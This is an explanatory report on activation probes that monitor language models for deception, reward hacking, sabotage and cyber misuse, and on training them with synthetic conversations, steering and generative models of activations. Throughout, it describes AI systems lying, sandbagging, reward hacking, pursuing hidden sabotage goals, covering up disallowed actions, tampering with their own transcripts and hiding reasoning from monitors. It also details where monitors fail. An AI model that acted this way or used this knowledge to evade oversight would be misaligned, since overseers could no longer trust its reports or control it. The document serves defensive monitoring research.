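# Synthetic internal states for training and stress-testing activation monitors

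## What activation monitors read, and why examples are scarce

An activation monitor is a program that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model runs, and raises an alarm when they match a pattern its builders have linked to something unwanted, such as an attempt to deceive the user. Most monitors learn the pattern from examples, but good examples are scarce for the states that most worry safety researchers. Researchers make up for the shortage in several ways. One of the newest is to produce the internal states with a generative model, sometimes from only a written description.

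### From activation to alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, a vector called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as encoding the model's internal state in a form that is rich in information but opaque to a person who sees only the raw numbers.

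Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual place to read a transformer's activations is the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each neuron in an MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Halfway through the layers, the residual stream at a given token is therefore the sum of many contributions. Some may concern the topic or the grammar, and others whether the current sentence is true.

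A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector and returns a score. The simplest common design, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. With weights $w = (1, -0.5)$ and constant $b = -1$, an activation $h = (3, 1)$ gives $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.82. A second activation, $h = (0.5, 2)$, gives $0.5 - 1 - 1 = -1.5$ and a score of about 0.18. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.7, only the first activation triggers the alarm.

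The weights come from labelled examples. The builder collects activations from cases where the unwanted state is present (positives) and cases where it is absent (negatives), then fits $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which pushes scores towards 1 on the positives and 0 on the negatives. A cruder method sets $w$ to the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives. Either way, the probe learns whatever separates the two sets. If every positive happens to mention money and no negative does, a probe meant to detect deception may detect mentions of money instead.

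A response of several hundred tokens yields several hundred scores, and the builder has to decide how to combine them, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes attention probes, which instead learn how much weight to give each token position, and production systems that join activations from several layers before scoring them. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, records the activation at every token and layer the operator has selected and sends it to the probes. Some probes run inline and can stop a request before the next token appears. Others run in parallel, and if they fall behind they lose data instead of slowing the model down.

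### Measuring a monitor

Papers on probes usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a threshold, but an operator has to choose one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is therefore a more practical measure. The operator runs the monitor on negatives, sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them (say 1%) raise an alarm, and then calculates the share of positives that score above the threshold.

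A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, the probe detects 56.8% of the positive runs. At 1%, it detects 18.9%, a drop of two thirds. The AUROC doesn't show this drop because it averages over all thresholds, while the operator uses one at the extreme end.

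Operators work at low false positive rates because they monitor so many responses. Suppose a service produces a million responses a day and 100 of them are deceptive. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 deceptive responses but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. With the same recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly 9% of alarms are real. The second setting is closer to what deployed systems need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to act against its safety training), compares classifiers at a threshold where they refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot traffic.

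A 1% false-alarm rate is easier to tolerate when each false alarm does little harm. Many systems therefore run a probe first, which needs very little compute compared with running the model, and pass whatever it flags to a slower and better judge. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a combination of probes and a small external classifier could be more robust than that classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. This is partly because the mistakes of a probe and a text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers.

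### Apollo Research's deception probes

The best-known test of a probe for deception is in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They tried two simple training sets. One consisted of contrasting instructions that told the model to be honest in half the cases and deceptive in the other half. The other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios.

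They then tested the probes on situations much less like the training data. In one, the model acts as a trading bot, receives an inside tip, and trades on it against company policy, and its manager then asks whether it knew anything in advance. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous knowledge. In a third, it plays a dishonest car salesman. Across the evaluation sets, the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

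These are strong results for a probe trained only on toy examples, and they are the main reason to think that easily made artificial training data can work well. But the 1% threshold was set on chat unrelated to deception, and the probe sometimes fired on the topic of deception where there was no intent to deceive. The 1% figure therefore does not cover harder negatives, such as a conversation about a fraud trial or a novel with a liar in it. GPT-4o also did about as well as the probe by reading the transcripts and judging whether the model had been deceptive, so most of the deception in the tests was visible in the text. An activation monitor is most valuable when the text shows no sign of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising for future monitoring but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

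### Monitors in 2026

Since that early study, developers have added probes to working systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added probes to production deployments of the company's Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal system for monitoring for misalignment. The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human responders.

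One reason to monitor activations is that reading what a model writes, including the chain of thought in which it reasons before answering, may not be enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that such reading may catch less as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful to a monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that work on methods that inspect activations directly has become more urgent.

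*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward for a task by cheating, for example by copying a memorised solution. It covers three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for agents, and finds reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. The researchers took two groups of simple, synthetic code examples, only a handful in total, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting direction also accompanies cheating in much more complicated settings. To check its meaning, they looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly, and found passages on Goodhart's law and on a machine-learning system that cheated at its task. Their probes also caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought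 had missed. In other comparisons, probes sometimes did better than monitors that read text and sometimes did worse, as *Telling FIBS* notes.

Reward hacking is convenient for testing a monitor because it happens so often. Cyber misuse is convenient because the evidence is in the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from a language model that judges the text, and excludes passages that this judge did not label from both training and evaluation. That works when a user is asking for help with an attack, but much less well for detecting what the monitored model itself intends. The paper also does not establish how its probes would perform against a model that tries to evade them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards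 or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### Why positives are scarce

Negative examples are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary traffic is negative, so an operator can estimate a monitor's false positive rate on a large number of conversations. Training the monitor and estimating its recall require positive examples. For the most serious states, there may be no examples that everyone accepts as positive.

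Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main thing holding up research on detecting strategic deception is a lack of examples the field can confidently label. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had also co-written the Apollo study.

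Part of the trouble is that deceptive behaviour need not involve a plan. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Similarly, if developers train a language model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model may only be carrying out a learned response to the name, with no view about what Alice will think. To tell which it is, a researcher has to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about its audience, which is slow even for a single example.

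Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is deceiving anyone. Safety-trained models seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers put them in fictional scenes that encourage it. Smith and colleagues looked at a scene from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When they asked the same model who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They raise the same objection to the insider-trading test, on which the Apollo probe did well. In that test, the model plays a trading bot named Alpha with an elaborate persona, and it is unclear whether anyone is being deceived from the model's point of view.

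A prompt can also change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found that it was very hard to convince otherwise. Its false answers about its identity were probably honest mistakes, which a labeller could have wrongly marked as lies.

Labeling examples by the model's chain of thought is usually reliable when the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, but this method labels every case of unspoken deception "honest". A probe trained on these labels may detect only talk of deceiving, and a test that uses the same labels could not reveal the problem.

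In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not deceive strategically at all in natural settings. The incidents of 2026 make that view harder to maintain. Lindsey mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up disallowed actions, and Goodfire reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such cases are valuable, but each one needs a forensic investigation, which in Lindsey's words often hinges on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A few dozen well-studied incidents would make a good test set for a monitor but a poor training set.

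Even a good collection of current examples might not resemble future cases. Smith and colleagues expect that stronger models may do more of their planning without words, or encode it in text that looks innocent. Deception already takes many forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while matching a probe to each kind after the fact would have raised it by 0.108. Building a monitor with a probe for each kind requires positive examples of every kind.

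*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how much a probe's performance can depend on its training examples. The experiments use probes that read from a model's activations which answer is true. Probes trained only on contexts in which the model answered as it should scored near zero AUROC on a model that had learned to answer falsely because falsehood was rewarded. This is far worse than guessing, since it means they ranked nearly every pair backwards. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts, with the answer symbols shuffled, reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, so the information was still in the activations. The first probes probably failed because they had no deceptive examples to learn from. In honest contexts the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on those contexts cannot learn which of the two to follow.

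### Three sources of positives

When real positive examples are scarce, a builder can write text meant to evoke the state, run the model on it and record the activations. This is the established method, and Apollo's instructed lies and Goodfire's code examples were both made this way. The activations are natural in the sense that the model computed them itself while processing text. But the text may have evoked only a performance of the intended state.

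Another source is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. A model organism can supply any amount of deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues had hoped that this would get around the labelling problem, but they came to doubt it because this training shapes what a model does and may only teach it to act deceptively by reflex, without any intention to deceive.

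The third source is generated states, which are activations that come from a generative model or from an edit to an existing activation, rather than from running the monitored model on some input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an activation reconstructor, which can produce such states by turning a written description into a vector. In principle, a builder could enter "the model intends to deceive the user and is hiding it", collect thousands of variations, and train or test a monitor on states that no one has yet observed. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this for a safety monitor with samples from a generative model of activations. Whether generated states can train or test a monitor for the states that a deceptive model would compute itself remains an open question.

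## Training monitors on synthetic conversations

Synthetic text is easy to produce and can substitute for real incidents. For some concepts, fewer than a hundred conversations generated by a language model are enough to train a good probe. A generative model of activations is worth building only if it provides something that training on synthetic text doesn't.

### The standard recipe

The builder first defines the property the monitor should detect. A language model, the generator, receives that definition with an example and writes a batch of conversations that fit it. Given another prompt, it writes conversations without the property, which serve as negatives. Checkervarty (2026) collected 300 conversations per class from each generator this way in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Each prompt listed openings the generator had already used,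 to keep it from repeating itself.

The builder then runs the monitored model on each finished conversation without generating any text and records the residual stream activations at a chosen layer. The builder fits a probe to these activations, using the requested class as the label.

Only the text of a synthetic conversation is artificial. The activations are natural states, so there is no need to check whether the model could reach them. However, the label may not accurately describe those activations. A conversation labelled "deceptive" contains an assistant's lie, but the monitored model did not write it. While reading the lie, the model may represent something closer to "the assistant in this text is lying" than to whatever it would compute when lying itself. Researchers call a response on-policy if the monitored model wrote it and off-policy if it did not.

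Apollo's pair of honest and deceptive instructions was a shortcut, and a probe's performance depends heavily on how such a pair is worded. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of prompt. They also got better results by aiming each pair at a specific kind of deception.

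### How many conversations a probe needs

Checkervarty measured how quickly probes improve as the synthetic training set grows. The experiments covered three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The probes read activations from four other models, with most of the work on Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT. The fourteen evaluation sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. Most of the sets for harm and instruction-following pair the same user message with a good reply and a bad one, so a probe that only recognised the topic would do no better than chance on those sets.

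For each combination, Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 conversations, drew eight different samples at each size, and fitted a curve to the resulting AUROCs:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training conversations, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ controls its steepness. The main quantity is the half-gain size $m$, the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. With $k = 1$, a probe with a half-gain size of 22 has made 78% of its eventual improvement after 80 conversations, while one with a half-gain size of 164 has made 33%.

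Checkervarty found a median half-gain size of 22 conversations for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. When the generator's prompt described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the high-stakes and harm probes and by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes. Concept and evaluation set together accounted for 42–45% of the variance in half-gain size (on a log scale), while the generator, the probed model and the prompt accounted for less than 10%. Using a better generator therefore does little to reduce the number of conversations a probe needs.

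The generator and its instructions matter more for the probe's eventual quality. With a general prompt that gave only the concept, instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 at 590 conversations, while the same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on the evaluation data. A detailed prompt raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. But writing a detailed prompt requires some idea of what the monitor will encounter in use, and there may be little to describe for a form of deception that nobody has seen.

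The curves are probably a little optimistic for a builder with few positive examples. Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it against several hundred or more labelled conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets, and such a builder would not have those conversations.

### The coverage test

Instruction probes may need so much training data because each way of disobeying an instruction is hard to learn, or because the ways have little in common and a probe has to learn each one separately. To distinguish these explanations, Checkervarty sorted the training conversations into kinds, one for each evaluation set. The instruction concept has six kinds, including unjustified refusals, replies that contradict a document the user supplied, and replies that keep answering an earlier question. The other two concepts have four each.

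In this test, one kind of conversation is the target, and probes are trained on three versions of the data: the target kind alone, the whole mixture, and the mixture without the target kind. All three probes are then tested on the evaluation set for the target kind. If the kinds can substitute for one another, a probe should learn about as fast from the whole mixture as from the target kind alone, and removing the target kind should reduce performance only slightly.

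Other kinds of conversation could not fully replace those in which a reply contradicts a supplied document. A probe needed about 31 conversations of this kind to make half its gain, but 117 from the mixture, and the other five kinds alone delivered only 38% of the gain. The opposite was true of doctor–patient dialogues, one of the high-stakes kinds. A probe made half its gain with about 6 conversations from the mixture, compared with 11 of the dialogues, and it gained more from the mixture when the dialogues were left out.

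All the figures in the table are medians. The first three columns use generated conversations. The last two come from a simpler check, in which Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and scored it on the others from the same source.

| Concept | Half-gain size, target kind only | Half-gain size, whole mixture | Share of gain without the target kind | Transfer AUROC, generated conversations | Transfer AUROC, real conversations |
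|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 11 | 117 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

(The mixture figures differ from the medians of 22, 22 and 164, probably because this test used only the detailed prompts and started from 2 conversations instead of 10.)

Within a kind, the three concepts are nearly equally easy to learn, requiring about 7 to 11 generated conversations or 9 to 17 real ones. They differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. This difference explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data.

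This is why adding a new kind of conversation can improve a probe more than adding many samples of an existing kind. Suppose a builder has 100 conversations of one kind and can add 20 more. The existing kind is already well past its half-gain size, so 20 more of the same will change little. If transfer to an uncovered kind is poor, 20 conversations of that kind could take the probe from near chance to most of its possible performance on it. If transfer is as good as it is for high-stakes situations, the probe already handles the new kind, and neither addition will help much.

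Checkervarty turns this into a rule for budgeting. With $K$ kinds and a transfer AUROC of $T$, the mixture needs roughly

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

times as many conversations as a single kind. Perfect transfer ($T = 1$) gives a multiplier of 1, and chance ($T = 0.5$) gives $K$. For instruction-following on real conversations, $K = 6$ and $T = 0.59$ give 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. On generated conversations, $T = 0.80$ gives 3.0, while the measured median over the evaluation sets was 6.3. The rule fell within a factor of two on twelve of fourteen sets with real data and on eight of thirteen with generated data.

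The weaker result on generated data is a problem for anyone building a monitor for a rare state, because generated data may be the only data available. For all three concepts, transfer between kinds looked better among generated conversations than among real ones. This may be because conversations from the same generator share features, such as a habitual way of writing a bad reply, that real examples of different kinds do not. A builder who measures transfer on generated text could then overestimate how much the probe covers.

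Probes trained on generated conversations also had a lower performance ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 0.99 to 1.00 for probes trained on real conversations of the target kind, and 0.84 to 0.96 for probes trained on generated conversations of the same kind. Adding more generated conversations did not close the gap. Using prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real samples raised the ceiling by up to 0.23, which suggests that the original generated conversations misrepresented the target kind in some respect.

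The three concepts in the table don't include deception, but it probably belongs near instruction-following. Whether a reply follows an instruction depends on how it relates to the request, and whether it is deceptive depends on how it relates to what the model believes, rather than on topic or tone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also suggests this placement, since it finds that single probes perform poorly across kinds of deception. If so, a deception monitor needs examples of many kinds, and ten or twenty of each may help a lot.

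### Kinds that builders leave out

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the coverage problem in a system meant for real users. The system's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data combined ordinary traffic, attack prompts selected and labelled by security experts, harmless questions that resemble attacks, and synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several turns. It contained no very long prompts, because storing and loading activations for up to a million tokens per prompt takes a lot of resources.

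A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% and 88%, respectively. The linear probe failed because averaging dilutes the attack's signal. If 50 tokens of a 500,000-token prompt contain the attack, they account for only one in 10,000 of the scores being averaged.

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. A new design that averages over short windows and takes the highest result missed 3% without training on any long prompts. A better architecture can therefore make up for some missing data, but the new design still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised inside a story, a kind absent from the training set. The team concluded that broad generalisation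 requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

A lie detector can show the same weakness when developers use it during training instead of deployment. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) uses a detector to decide which responses go to expensive, trusted reviewers during preference data collection. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. This improvement depended on the detector's training data covering the kind of data the model was learning from, and the method became brittle when the two differed.

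### Starting from a handful of real positives

Someone building a monitor may have only a few confirmed incidents but plenty of ordinary traffic. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested how well probes work in this situation on two tasks: identifying spam emails with probes on Gemma-2-9b, and identifying dishonest answers on the MASK honesty benchmark with probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers kept only examples where the model itself evidently knew the right answer, so that the probes would not simply detect ignorance.

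They trained probes on balanced sets, which had equal numbers of positives and negatives, and on sets that combined the same positives with all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. Extra negatives probably help because they cover more of the ordinary variation in activations, which makes the probe less likely to rely on a feature that three or four positives happen to share. Some of the benefit was specific to the training data, however. On a separate set of spam text messages, the probes trained with extra negatives had slightly lower recall.

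Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write new spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, and it fell most when the generator had started from very few emails. The probes seemed to learn the generator's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar to one another.

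These results are encouraging about data quantity, but they are weaker evidence about deception than the paper's title suggests. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried the synthetic positives only on spam, which they acknowledge is an easy concept for a modern language model. The honesty task has the same problem with role-play that Smith and colleagues found in MASK. Each test set also contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. A builder with three real incidents could train a probe on them but would have almost nothing left to test it with.

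This and the coverage results narrow what generated states could usefully add. A thousand more examples of a kind that ten or twenty conversations already cover would probably do little, whether as text or as activations. To be useful, generated states would have to represent a known kind more faithfully than invented text does, or cover a kind that no writer has thought to describe. They might also help with states that text does not reliably evoke, such as an intention to deceive in a model that is not role-playing. Nobody has yet shown that they can do any of this. The emails also point to a risk, since a generator that starts from a few examples can produce a large set with little variety.

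### Lies the model did not write

When a monitor is trained on off-policy text, the monitored model always processes lies it did not generate, and adding more kinds of conversation may not solve this problem. Researchers at Anthropic offer one hypothesis for the discouraging record of lie detectors, which is that detectors trained on off-policy lies may learn the wrong features. According to Checkervarty, *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) found that the effect of the generation strategy "varies greatly by behaviour" and matters most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. Deception is such a behaviour. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

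The best evidence that off-policy text can work comes from FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset from the research organisation FAR.AI. It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, almost none of which came from the models whose activations the probes read. *Telling FIBS* avoids disputes over what counts as deceptive intent by choosing a narrower target, knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training data, something earlier in the transcript establishes the truth, so the label does not depend on which model processes the transcript.

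About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question. In a typical case, the assistant answers a question honestly or dishonestly, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. All four combinations appear. If the assistant lies and then admits it, the final answer is honest, and if it tells the truth and then says it didn't, the final answer is false. To succeed, a probe therefore has to check the final answer against what came before, rather than just detect a lie somewhere in the conversation.

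The probe can monitor agents using the same kind of question. After each tool call, the system inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The alarm score is the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels out anything about the episode that would raise both equally.

FAR.AI tested the probes on two collections of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task while doing their normal work. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began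 than a monitor built on Kimi K3.

These probes succeeded in detecting sabotage that the monitored models carried out themselves, despite being trained off-policy on synthetic text. However, the agents had an instruction to pursue a side task in their context, so a denial contradicted something they had just read. A model that formed a harmful aim on its own might represent it differently. The researchers also set each threshold on the same episodes they used to measure recall, which can make the result look slightly better than it would be on new traffic. They warn that false positives may be a problem in deployment. On BashArena, long episodes caused false alarms until the researchers changed the question to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

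FAR.AI's probes kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 transcripts, whereas Checkervarty found that 80 conversations can be nearly enough. Coverage alone can't explain the difference, because FAR.AI kept all 28 families and varied only the number of transcripts from each. Even the smallest set, about 3,000 transcripts, had more than 100 per family. Part of the explanation may be that an agent sabotaging a coding task looks unlike anything in the training data, so the probe benefits from variety within each family as well as between them. FAR.AI's largest probes also have far more parameters to fit than a linear probe. A small synthetic set may therefore be enough for the kinds of conversation it contains, but detecting a quite different kind can take vastly more data.

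The probes were much weaker on small models. Changing the wording of the follow-up question moved AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, compared with at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more. Only 5.5% of the dataset's transcripts contain any reasoning, and most of its situations are simple and artificial. FAR.AI followed it in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios in several domains, intended to test how well probes trained on it detect deception and sabotage.

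### Beliefs that training put there

A harder test uses falsehoods that no reader could recognise from the transcript. For example, a model's denial that it has a hidden goal can read the same whether it is lying or honest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 model organisms with hidden beliefs that they verified in the models' written reasoning. Lie detectors that read activations or next-word probabilities had worked on models instructed to lie, but all of them did much worse on these organisms. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues note that this judge had an advantage, because their verification method favoured beliefs that show up in the reasoning.

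*Telling FIBS* reports better results on seven of their organisms and one new one. Probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last, which deliberately does badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that this last model may not, in that context, believe that it has the goal. When they placed an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

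The two sets of results are less contradictory than they appear. FAR.AI kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged. This made the labels cleaner but removed ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest for a probe. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied, gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for FAR.AI's most flexible probe. On these model organisms, synthetic text was enough to train a good detector of some hidden beliefs, but reading the activations had little advantage over asking the model directly.

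FAR.AI's new model organism recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when its system prompt marks the user as a business customer, and it denies this goal when asked. The probe identified those denials almost perfectly. For users on the free tier, the same model behaves normally and gives the same denial, but the probe caught only 2% of these denials at a 2% false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona does not "believe" it has the goal. Even a monitor that detects a state perfectly will not flag a response produced while that state is inactive, whatever data it was trained on.

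### Using steering to write the text

Safety training makes models reluctant to produce the bad responses that a generator needs to write. One way around this is to change the generator's activations while it writes. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that pushes a model towards some behaviour. The usual method adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $h$: $h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

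In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether steered responses are good training data. They worked with four concepts: unfaithfulness to a supplied document, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each concept, they used four methods to compute steering vectors from 128 pairs of good and bad examples, then steered the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at seven strengths. They replaced every bad response in the original training set with a steered one, trained a detector on the result, and tested it on real, unsteered responses. For comparison, they trained another detector on bad responses that OLMo-2 produced under adversarial prompts.

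The best steered data beat the prompted data on three of the four concepts, all except toxicity. But only 29 of the 112 main steering runs beat prompting, and 19 of those were for unfaithfulness. A further experiment steered one layer at a time instead of all of them, and 12 of its 24 runs beat prompting, bringing the total to 41 of 136. Because this experiment used only unfaithfulness, the concept where steering already worked best, its higher success rate is weak evidence about one-layer steering in general.

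The headline comparison also favors steering. For each concept, it compares the best of 28 steered runs with a single run on prompted data. With so many attempts, some steered runs would win by chance even if the methods were equally good. Chance is a poor explanation for the unfaithfulness result, where 19 of 28 runs won, but the two wins for hallucination are much less convincing.

Stronger steering made the responses show the intended behaviour more clearly, but also made them less coherent and usually more alike. For both sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the datasets that showed the behaviour most clearly tended to produce worse detectors. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength with a score that combines success, coherence and diversity. This score correlated positively with the detector's AUROC for every concept, but only moderately, at no more than 0.49 in the main runs.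 A set of positives can match its label well and still be too uniform to train a good detector, which agrees with the trouble Tyagi and Heimersheim had with large numbers of generated emails.

In this experiment, Deshpande and colleagues altered activations inside OLMo-2 only to generate responses, and never used the altered activations as training examples. Their detector was a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model that reads the finished responses, so the result is not direct evidence about activation probes. To train a probe on the same responses, a builder would run the monitored model over them without the steering vector and record its activations.

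## Training and sampling a generative model of activations

A builder could train a monitor directly on steered vectors instead of using steering to write text, but steering can produce a vector that the monitored model would never compute. A generative model of activations learns which vectors the monitored model computes. It can then produce new vectors that resemble them, or move an edited vector closer to them.

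The Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a generative model of activations, built for two of Meta's Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran each model on documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer. They kept the activation at every token position except the special token that opens each document, and stopped at one billion activations.

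Each activation from the larger model has 4,096 entries, so a billion of them would fill about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. To avoid storing them all, Luo and colleagues used one process to compute activations and put them in a small buffer, while another trained the generative model on the buffer's contents and then emptied it.

Before training, they standardised the activations by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every entry then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as the random noise used in training. Without this step, the noise would obscure entries with a small range and barely affect those with a large one. After sampling, they reverse the calculation to return the vector to the scale of the original activations.

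### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into data in small steps. Take a standardised activation $z_0$ and a vector $\epsilon$ of the same length, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$z_t = (1 - t)z_0 + t\epsilon$$

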